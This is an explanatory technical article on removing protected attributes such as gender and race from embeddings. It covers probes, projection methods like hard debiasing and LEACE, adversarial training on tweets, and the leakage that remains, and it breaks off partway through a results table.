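# Removing a protected attribute from embeddings instead of fine-tuning the model: methods, failures and what stays recoverable

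## What it means to remove an attribute from an embedding

An embedding is a vector of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. The language model BERT turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and larger models use several thousand. No single number has an assigned meaning. Training adjusts the model so that inputs that are alike in ways relevant to its task get similar vectors. Other programs then use these vectors instead of the original text or image. In a language model, "embedding" also covers activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while the model runs.

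Embeddings often contain information that a task doesn't need. An embedding used to predict a person's occupation may also reveal their gender, and one used to detect a collapsed lung may reveal past treatment. The protected attribute, z, is the property to be removed, and the task label, y, is what the embedding is meant to predict. An eraser is any function that edits an embedding x to remove information about z, producing a new embedding x'. Utility is how well x' still predicts y. The rationale for erasure is that if nothing in x' predicts z, a decision computed from x' alone cannot depend on z. An alternative approach, fine-tuning, trains the model further until its outputs treat groups that differ in z more alike.

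### How a probe detects an attribute

A probe is a small classifier trained on embeddings to test what they encode. The researcher collects inputs whose z is known, stores the model's embedding x for each, trains the probe to predict z from x, and scores it on held-out inputs. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum, w·x + b, and convert it into a probability. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) uses linear probes for race and ethnicity, with final-layer activations averaged over each text and one set of weights per group. Each set of weights then serves as that group's direction in the embedding space.

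*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a typical result. It used probes to predict the gender of the name at the end of a prompt from each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. The probes scored about 0.50, which is chance, at the input layer and 0.717 by layer 5. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji suits a sentence. They recovered an author's race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, and gender and age with about 67%, where guessing would give 50%. This did not surprise them, because emoji use varies with all three.

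Probe scores can mislead in both directions. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a linear probe's score depends on the shape of the groups in the space, the share of inputs that carry any demographic evidence, and the sample size, so a low score may only mean that the sample was too small. A high score may only reflect the words in the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that read a user's age and gender from a chatbot's activations with scores of 0.98 and 0.94. A classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.98 and 0.92, so the probes are poor evidence that the model has formed a representation of its user. This objection matters less for removal, because anyone who has the vectors can still extract the attribute, whether or not the model uses it.

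### Why deleting names is not enough

Deleting explicit gender indicators from the input text can leave gender partly predictable from the remaining words. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from 397,340 online biographies. They then drew a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not reveal gender, and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining words. A classifier that used only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining clues included words like "husband" and "mother", but so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

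Even a longer list of forbidden words can leave gender detectable. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier still separated "male" from "female" résumés with an AUROC of 0.900 for ChatGPT's texts and 0.915 for Gemini's. (AUROC, explained below, runs from 0.5 at chance to 1.) The steadiest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist that few people would put on a list of gendered words. The models used it more often when the name was a woman's.

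Ethnicity was nearly unrecoverable from those same résumés, but that depends on what a document contains. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies and club activities to nameless Singaporean résumés, and language models then inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. The added markers were deliberately stereotypical, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. When clues are spread through a text, its embedding is likely to inherit them, which is a reason to edit the vectors instead of the text.

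### Three families of methods

Projection edits finished embeddings. It needs a sample in which both x and z are known. From this it finds a direction in which the groups differ, and it flattens every vector along that direction. With a direction v of length 1, the simplest version is

x' = x − (v·x)v.

The method is post-hoc because it leaves the model that produced x unchanged. Once fitted, the eraser can edit new vectors without z labels. Methods differ in how they choose directions, how many they remove, and how much else they change. LEACE, a later method, has a formula for the smallest sufficient edit. Some post-hoc erasers are not projections. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains small networks on the finished vectors, also leaving the original model unchanged.

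Adversarial training intervenes while the vectors are being made. An encoder turns the input into x, and two classifiers sit on top of it: one predicts y, while the other, the adversary, predicts z. The adversary learns to reduce its own error. The encoder learns to reduce

(error on y) − (adversary's error on z),

so a change that helps the adversary counts against the encoder. This takes labels for both y and z, and control over the encoder's training.

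Fine-tuning on bias-reducing data changes the model's weights. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compare several ways to prepare this data: removing names and gendered words from the texts, balancing the sample so that each occupation has as many women as men, or adding copies of the texts with the genders swapped. The model then trains to predict y as usual. Balancing requires labels for z, while removing words requires only a word list. The training objective has no term for what x encodes, and the usual test measures the model's output, for example by comparing the share of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons with the same share for male surgeons.

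The families overlap because fine-tuning can include an adversary. Akbari and colleagues therefore class one such method, Adversarial Scrubbing, as fine-tuning, and they list another method, FaRM, as post-hoc in one form and fine-tuned in another. The approaches differ more clearly in whether they target information in the vectors or differences in the outputs.

### Four things that "residual bias" can mean

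Any removal method may leave something behind. Papers call this residual bias, a phrase that covers four different findings. Three of them involve an attacker, a probe trained on x' after the removal to recover z. Leakage is the amount by which the attacker beats chance.

- Linear leakage: an attacker limited to weighted sums of x' recovers z.
- Nonlinear leakage: an attacker free to use curves, thresholds and combinations, such as a small neural network, recovers z.
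- Conditional leakage: x' gives information about z beyond what y already reveals.
- Expressed bias: the system's outputs or decisions still differ between the groups.

The first three are forms of encoded bias. Conditional leakage needs its own test because y and z are often correlated; a diagnosis, for example, can already help predict a treatment. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a minimal case in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Let y and z be independent coin flips, and let x' be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Then x' alone doesn't help predict z, but x' and y together determine it exactly.

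The bias encoded in embeddings can also differ from the bias expressed in a model's outputs. When Orgad and colleagues trained an occupation classifier on a gender-balanced sample and kept the underlying language model frozen, the outputs became less biased although the embeddings had not changed. Leininger and colleagues warn that recoverable gender is not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring, since the harm depends on whether and how a screening system uses the signal.

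### Linear and nonlinear guardedness

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness relative to a family of predictors. An embedding guards an attribute if no predictor in that family does better than a guess that ignores the embedding. For linear guardedness, the family is all predictors of the form w·x' + b, and none of them may achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the average penalty over several predictions is never smaller than the penalty at their average. Squared error and the logarithmic loss of logistic regression are both convex.

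Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. With two groups, convexity of the loss makes a linear predictor's average loss within each group at least as large as the loss at that group's average score. Because the score is linear, the average score is the score of the group's mean embedding. If the two means are equal, both groups have the same average score, c, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess of c. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and tilting the weights slightly towards the difference lowers the logarithmic loss, so a linear predictor can beat every constant guess.

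There is an equivalent form in terms of covariance. Code the groups as z = 0 and z = 1, write μ₀ and μ₁ for their mean embeddings, and let p be the share of cases with z = 1. Then

Cov(x', z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

which is zero exactly when the means coincide. An eraser can therefore achieve linear guardedness by setting one set of covariances to zero.

Nonlinear guardedness means that no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can beat a constant guess. This requires x' and z to be statistically independent, so the whole distribution of x' must be the same in every group, not just its mean. An embedding can satisfy linear guardedness without meeting this condition. Suppose x' is a single number that is −1 or +1 in group A and −3 or +3 in group B, with all four values equally common. Both groups have a mean of 0, so logistic regression on x' can do no better than predicting 50% every time. But checking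 whether the absolute value is above 2 identifies the group without error.

The linear guarantee covers only scores under convex losses, not hard cut-offs. In the same example, the rule "call it B if the value is above 2" gets both A values and +3 right and misses only −3, for an accuracy of 75%. Ravfogel and colleagues found a related gap in the predictions of downstream classifiers. Suppose group A occupies two opposite quadrants of a plane and group B the other two, with all four clusters equally large and equally far from the centre. The two groups have the same mean, but a linear classifier with four classes can learn to predict the quadrant, which reveals the group. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that predictions cannot leak the group in this way when there are only two output classes.

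### Measuring what is left

Leakage is measured as distance from chance, so the chance level has to be set correctly. It is 50% accuracy for two equally common groups, but when the groups are unequal, the proper reference is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common group. In the hospital data that He and colleagues use, 1,423 of 19,237 chest radiographs show a chest tube. Always answering "no tube" would be correct 92.6% of the time, so an attacker with 93% accuracy has learned almost nothing.

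AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random image with a tube than to a random image without one, with ties counting one half. A score unrelated to the tube has an AUROC of 0.5, however rare tubes are. But AUROC still measures only one score at a time. In the example of groups A and B, using the raw value as the score gives an AUROC of 0.5, because +3 is above both A values and −3 is below both.

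The attacker must also be newly trained. Suppose an embedding stores gender in both its first and second coordinates, and the old probe relied on the first. Deleting that coordinate makes the old probe fail, but a new one learns to use the second. The same thing happens with adversarial training. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's runs, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, apparently a complete success, but a new attacker with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%.

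Held-out data matter because an attacker can memorise its training examples, which exaggerates leakage, and because an eraser equalises the group means only in the sample used to fit it. He and colleagues point out that a fully fitted logistic probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on that sample by construction, so the result doesn't show whether the attribute can be recovered in other patients. They fit the eraser on one set of patients, train attackers on a second and score them on a third.

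Even a careful test covers only the attackers tried, so Akbari and colleagues run several nonlinear ones and report the most accurate. A leakage figure also needs a utility figure beside it, because replacing every embedding with zeros would guard the attribute perfectly but leave nothing from which to predict y.

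## Word embeddings: subtracting the gender direction

Projection methods began with static word embeddings, which give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from which words occur near one another in a large body of text. Current language models instead compute a new vector each time a word appears, and research on gender bias has moved to those models, as *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) recounts. The results in this section are therefore mainly of historical interest, but they started a dispute that has continued with newer models about whether an attribute is gone or only harder to detect.

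In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) studied a word2vec embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors reflect relationships between words. For example, man − woman is close to king − queen, and also to computer programmer − homemaker. They used the embedding to generate 150 pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each pair. At least half of the workers considered 29 of the pairs, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, to be gender stereotypes.

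### From word pairs to an edited embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man and daughter/son, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single pair would be unreliable, since "man" can also mean humanity or, as a verb, to staff something. They therefore applied principal component analysis to all ten differences, to find the direction along which they varied most. One direction, v, accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction.

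They then chose which words would lose their gender component. They listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", and trained a linear classifier to find others, which brought the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of 3 million. They treated every other word as neutral, subtracted its component along v and rescaled the result to length 1. For example, in an invented embedding with three coordinates, v might be (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of "nurse" along v is 0.6. Subtracting it gives (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0).

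Subtraction alone can leave "nurse" closer to one word of a pair, because the two words may differ in more than v. Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The edited "nurse" has a similarity (dot product) of 0.6 with "she" and 0 with "he". The last step, equalising, corrects this. If μ is the mean of the pair and ν is μ without its component along v, the two words become

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v.

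Here ν is (0, 0.3, 0.4), so "she" becomes about (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) and "he" becomes about (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4). Both now have a similarity of 0.3 with "nurse". In the real embedding, this step made "babysit" as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". It also erased useful distinctions between paired words. For example, only "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

Direct bias is the average of |cos(x, v)| over the neutral words. For 327 occupations it was 0.08 before the edit. Afterwards it is zero for every word treated as neutral, because the measure uses the same direction that the method deletes. Crowd workers' judgments give more independent evidence. They judged 19% of generated pairs stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

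Other tests did find that the edit damages legitimate gender associations. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) re-implemented the method and tested it on family analogies, such as boy : girl :: nephew : niece. On embeddings trained on a news corpus, the error rate was 9.3% without the edit and 27.1% with the best version of it. The choice of neutral words may be partly responsible. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that the extended list of gendered words included "wolf_cub" but not "godfather". With that list, the edit preserved only 16.5% of appropriate strongly gendered analogies, but 80.0% of biased ones. A different rule for selecting words, with the same subtraction, changed these figures to 94.9% and 36.7%.

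Bolukbasi and colleagues had already identified a problem beyond direct bias. Neutral words can have gendered associations with each other, which they called "indirect bias". For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". After the edit, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is due to gender, and they did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

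### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, made that measurement on the edited Google News embedding, which they call hard-debiased, and on GN-GloVe, which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained from scratch in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. GN-GloVe adds two terms to GloVe's training objective. One pushes male and female words apart in the last coordinate, and the other penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction in the remaining coordinates. A user can then drop the last coordinate.

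Gonen and Goldberg first removed words that are gendered by definition. They scored the rest by their projection on he − she in the unedited embedding and took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. The female-biased words included "petite" and "sassy", and the male-biased words included "burly" and "rookie". They then used k-means to sort the 1,000 edited vectors into two clusters without using the gender labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the original bias. In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the original bias of the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

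| Test | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The protected attribute z in these tests is the side of the he–she axis on which a word originally lay, so the results show that the remaining coordinates still predict the deleted one. The tests used the most strongly biased words, and mildly biased ones would probably be harder to classify. The classifier in the table was nonlinear, but a linear one can also recover z. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) repeated the test with a linear classifier and got 92.5% for GloVe vectors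 edited by the 2016 method and 99.1% for GN-GloVe.

### Why biased words stay together

The similarity of two words of length 1 is the sum of a part along v and a part from all other directions:

x₁·x₂ = (v·x₁)(v·x₂) + (the rest).

If two occupation words each have the average component of 0.08 along the gender direction v, that direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. Removing it moves each word away from "he" or "she" but barely changes its distance from other neutral words. "Nurse" stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its original bias is still recoverable from those neighbours.

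The invented embedding shows the same thing. If we add "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "captain" at (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48), subtraction and rescaling move them to (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). The similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, and its similarity to "captain" goes from −0.87 to −0.80. A new attacker can recover the old bias from the sign of the second coordinate.

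Removing a single direction can be enough to hide gender bias from a linear classifier, even though *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) put the number of biased directions in real embeddings at dozens to hundreds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) took 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words, computed the mean vector of each group and removed the direction between the two means. A linear classifier's accuracy then dropped to 50.6%. This agrees with the theorem of Belrose and colleagues that equal group means are enough for linear guardedness. It also suggests that the 2016 method failed against linear classifiers mainly because it removed the wrong direction. That method used ten pairs of explicitly gendered words, which give the direction that separates "he" from "she", and this differs slightly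 from the direction that separates "captain" from "nurse".

Removing the better direction still left much of the gender information in place. A small neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy. Among the 100 nearest neighbours of stereotyped professions, the share that had originally leaned towards the same gender as the profession fell only from 85.2% to 74.5%. The claim that gender occupies many directions therefore holds for nonlinear attackers and for neighbourhoods, but a single well-chosen projection can stop a linear attacker from recovering gender.

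### Would a longer list of pairs have worked?

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended subspace projection with a proof. GloVe and a common form of word2vec implicitly approximate a large table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with each context word. They approximate each entry by the dot product of the word's vector x and the context word's context vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased with respect to a pair, such as man/woman, if its entries for the two members are equal.

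Now remove from x every direction in the span of the pair differences. For each listed pair with vectors a and b, the edited vector satisfies x'·(a − b) = 0. If the vectors reproduce M exactly, and the context vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ, the difference between the two entries is

λ x'·(a − b) = 0.

The edited vectors then match those from a corpus in which every other word is associated equally with both members of each pair. The proof requires removing the whole span of the differences from vectors that have not been rescaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the top principal component, and they had already rescaled their vectors.

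The guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Editing with man/woman may not make a word neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference between those two vectors may point in a different direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words. But Ethayarajh and colleagues define an unbiased word only by its associations with the paired words. Their definition doesn't restrict how closely "nurse" is associated with "receptionist", so an embedding can satisfy the theorem and keep its clusters.

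Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues ran experiments that bear on this reply. They added 5,000 paired first names to the equalising step, and a measure of how well clusters matched gender fell by only 11% on the news corpus and 1% on Wikipedia. They did not use the names to define the gender direction, so this does not fully test the theorem. They also swapped gendered words and first names for their counterparts in about half of the documents and trained new embeddings on the result. The cluster measure then fell by 58% on the news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia. A classifier still recovered the original bias of Wikipedia words with 88.9% accuracy, so even training on a more balanced corpus left most of the signal that Gonen and Goldberg had found.

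Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) came closer to removing the whole span in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, where they deleted more and more principal components of the gender-pair differences from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. Direct bias fell almost to zero once they removed the first component. They also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how similar two groups of words, such as career and family words, are to male and female terms. As they removed more components, WEAT scores rose and fell irregularly, while the vectors moved further from their original positions and lost more of their original neighbours. The WEAT result is weaker evidence than the clusters and the classifiers, because WEAT scores can depend heavily on the terms chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine"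 and "feminine", but as more female when they used "man" and "woman".

Some of the associations that remain may also be legitimate. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" are both stereotypically male, but their association with each other may have little to do with gender. Removing every trace of the original bias could destroy such links.

### Recoverable gender and biased behaviour

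Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from words that are only implicitly gendered. They showed that the gender information was available to such a classifier, but did not train one. Zhao and colleagues tested a system's behaviour on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. They compared its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. The gap was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe vectors and 16.1 with GN-GloVe vectors after their gender coordinate was removed, even though gender remained almost fully recoverable from the GN-GloVe vectors.

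Dawkins built a harder test, SoWinoBias, that contains no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" gives a sentence that contradicts the stereotype. Bias is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence, with 4,096 of each. The comparison included RAN-GloVe, which pushes apart neutral words whose closeness depends on gender, and INLP-GloVe, which is made by repeated linear projections. Dawkins also retrained each coreference system on data that included gender-swapped copies of the texts.

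| Embedding | Linear classifier recovers gender | Nonlinear classifier recovers gender | SoWinoBias gap (points) | Gap with gender-swapped training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unedited | 100% | 100% | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| 2016 method | 92.5% | 94.6% | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 99.1% | 99.4% | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-GloVe | 95.3% | 96.0% | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP-GloVe | 52.9% | 74.8% | 22.4 | 8.3 |

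How well an embedding hid gender was a poor guide to the system's behaviour. INLP-GloVe hid gender best but had the largest gap without swapped data, and GN-GloVe, which hid almost nothing, had the smallest gap once the system trained on swapped data. In an older coreference system, tested on sentences with "he" and "she", RAN-GloVe had a gap of only 0.4 points. Changing the training data also helped more than editing the vectors. Unedited GloVe with swapped data had a smaller gap than any edited embedding without it. However, adding swapped data nearly doubled the gap for the 2016 method.

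These figures support the claim that an embedding can do well on a bias test while gender stays recoverable. They are weaker evidence that linear removal fails to stop latent bias, because Dawkins's system also used unedited vectors from ELMo, an early contextual language model. The association between "nurse" and "beautiful" could have come from the ELMo vectors even if the edited GloVe vectors no longer contained it.

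## Tweets: training an encoder against an adversary

Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from trained word vectors after a direction had been subtracted from them. Adversarial training offers a way past this limit, because the adversary can be a neural network and the encoder can change any aspect of its vectors in response. The best-known tests used tweets, with the author's race, gender or age as the protected attribute.

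### The objective and gradient reversal

Write t for the text of a tweet, h for the encoder, c for the task classifier and a for the adversary. The encoder's output, h(t), is the edited embedding x', because the removal happens while the encoder trains. With L as the logarithmic loss, averaged over the tweets, training looks for

min over h and c, max over a, of L(c(h(t)), y) − λ L(a(h(t)), z).

Because the adversary's loss is subtracted, the adversary maximises the expression by reducing that loss, while the encoder lowers the expression by increasing the loss. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two terms.

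*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced a simple way to train all three parts at once. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes x' forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it back to the encoder. The adversary still learns to lower its own loss, while the reversed gradient changes the encoder in ways that raise that loss.

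Suppose the task loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to one encoder weight, and the adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.5, so raising the weight slightly would lower both losses. With λ = 1, the encoder's combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the update lowers the weight, which hides z better but reduces task accuracy somewhat. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so the update raises the weight a little because the task now counts for more.

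Ganin and colleagues wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews, so their z was the source of the text. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the same objective to fairness. They hid gender from a predictor of income and race from a predictor of hospital readmission. They also described the method's main weakness, which is that in theory the adversary should reach its optimum before each encoder step. They called this unrealistic and alternated steps instead, with no guarantee of convergence. The encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor.

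### What a new attacker recovered from tweets

The race labels come from a dataset that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They collected 59.2 million tweets with locations attached, sent in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States. They matched each location to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people and averaged the racial make-up of the areas each user tweeted from. They then fitted a statistical model that links words to demographics and used it to estimate the demographic mix in each tweet. They call the census figures a rough proxy and note that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American.

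Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model classified as African-American English or Standard American English with over 80% confidence, and used dialect as a proxy for whether the writer was Black or white. Their race label is therefore a property of the wording, which makes it unusually easy to recover. For gender and age (18–34 against 35 and over), they used tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

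One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. The researchers took these labels from the tweet's emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The other task was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user, again after deleting the mention. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would give 50% accuracy on both y and z. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. The classifier, the adversary and the later attacker each had one hidden layer.

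| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training removed information, but the amount varied a lot. It cut the leakage of race on the sentiment task by more than half, and the leakage of gender by only about a sixth.

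Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not removed the protected information even from the tweets it was trained on. Attackers trained on part of that data and tested on the rest still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker recovered race with 59.7% accuracy. Rare words may be one reason. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly by race contained rarer words than tweets on which they were guessing, and the encoder has few chances to unlearn what a rare word signals.

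They then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways.

- Larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, did not help with race. For gender the largest did best, and for age the smallest enlargement, to 500 units.
- Heavier weights on the adversary reduced the leakage of gender and age but not of race. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never got beyond guessing.
- Five adversaries with different random starting weights lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the main task could not train at all.

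Combining these changes did not help further. The problem was worse on a skewed dataset, where race and sentiment went together 80% of the time. Attributes and outcomes are often correlated like this in practice. Without an adversary, the attacker recovered race with 73.5% accuracy. One adversary of the standard size reduced this to 60.6%, and every larger one did worse. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

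### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The lowest logarithmic loss that any predictor of z can reach from x' is H(z | x'), the uncertainty about z that remains once x' is known. For two equally common groups, this is at most ln 2, about 0.69, and it reaches that maximum only when x' and z are independent, which is nonlinear guardedness. An encoder that raised a perfect adversary's loss to 0.69 would therefore have removed all information about z. But a real adversary's loss can be higher than H(z | x'), so a loss of 0.69 shows only that H(z | x') is at most 0.69, which is true of any embedding. Guaranteeing removal would require a lower bound on H(z | x'), which training does not provide.

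Real adversaries fall short partly because their capacity is limited. A linear adversary can do no better than chance once the group means are equal. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may recover what a weak one missed. But a more complex adversary isn't always better. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) removed a different kind of unwanted signal from sentence vectors. Both linear and nonlinear attackers recovered less of that signal when the encoder had been trained against an adversary of the same type as the attacker.

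Capacity cannot explain the gap that Elazar and Goldberg found, because their attacker had the same architecture and data as the adversary. The gap arises because the attacker trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing. Suppose x' is a single number, +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary has learned that positive means A. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss by swapping the signs. The adversary is then wrong every time until it relearns the rule, and the encoder can swap again. The adversary's accuracy may average around 50% over training, although a new attacker trained on the encoder frozen at any point would identify the group without error.

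Training may also stop at a bad point or fail altogether. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the method as "hard to get right" and says it diverges quickly if the settings are wrong. *BLIND* (2022) dropped adversarial training as a baseline because it was too unstable.

### Does the leak carry over to other people's tweets?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned the significance of the leak. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the attackers on texts from other sources. After adversarial training, the attackers recovered gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on held-out tweets from the original collection, written by people absent from the training set. On a new sample of tweets by 100 people, gender accuracy was 52.6%, which they did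 not find significantly different from chance. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy was mostly within two points of 50%. The clearest exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

More surprisingly, the attackers did no better on new sources when the encoder had trained without an adversary. Their accuracy at predicting age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less on the new sources. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias a model's decisions about other people. In a small supporting test, 28 volunteers could not tell the author's gender from the tweets the attackers had classified most confidently.

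This changes what the gender and age results mean, but some of the original finding still stands. Barrett and colleagues did not test race, where the signal is dialect and probably depends less on the sample. They also tested an attacker on a different source from the one it was trained on. Their experiment doesn't show how well an attacker trained on labelled examples from the new source would work. That kind of attack is the relevant one for a company worried about outsiders who hold its vectors and some matching labels.

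### Fairer predictions from an embedding that still leaks

Elazar and Goldberg expected a guarded embedding to make decisions fair. If x' is independent of z, a classifier that reads only x' gives both groups the same share of positive predictions. Its error rates can still differ between the groups on balanced data, though Elazar and Goldberg argued that they must be equal. Suppose x' is a single bit, the predicted sentiment, and is right for 90% of tweets in one dialect and 70% in the other, for happy and sad tweets alike. Half of the predictions are "happy" in each dialect, so x' is independent of dialect, but errors are three times as common in the second dialect as in the first.

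Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found the opposite combination, with more equal errors and an embedding that still leaks. They suspected that several adversaries with different starting weights end up learning much the same thing. They therefore added a penalty,

λ_diff × the sum, over pairs of adversaries i and j, of ‖hᵢᵀhⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the output of adversary i's hidden layers. The penalty is smallest when the adversaries use unrelated features, so the encoder has to hide z from several directions at once.

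The experiment used the dialect tweets, with training data skewed so that 80% of tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% in the other were sad. The test data were balanced. The encoder was DeepMoji with frozen weights, followed by two trainable layers. Each gap in the table is the difference between the dialects in the share of happy tweets, or of sad tweets, that the model labelled correctly. The attackers were linear. INLP is the method of repeated linear projections.

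| Method | Accuracy | Gap, happy tweets (points) | Gap, sad tweets (points) | Attacker on last hidden layer | Attacker on output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
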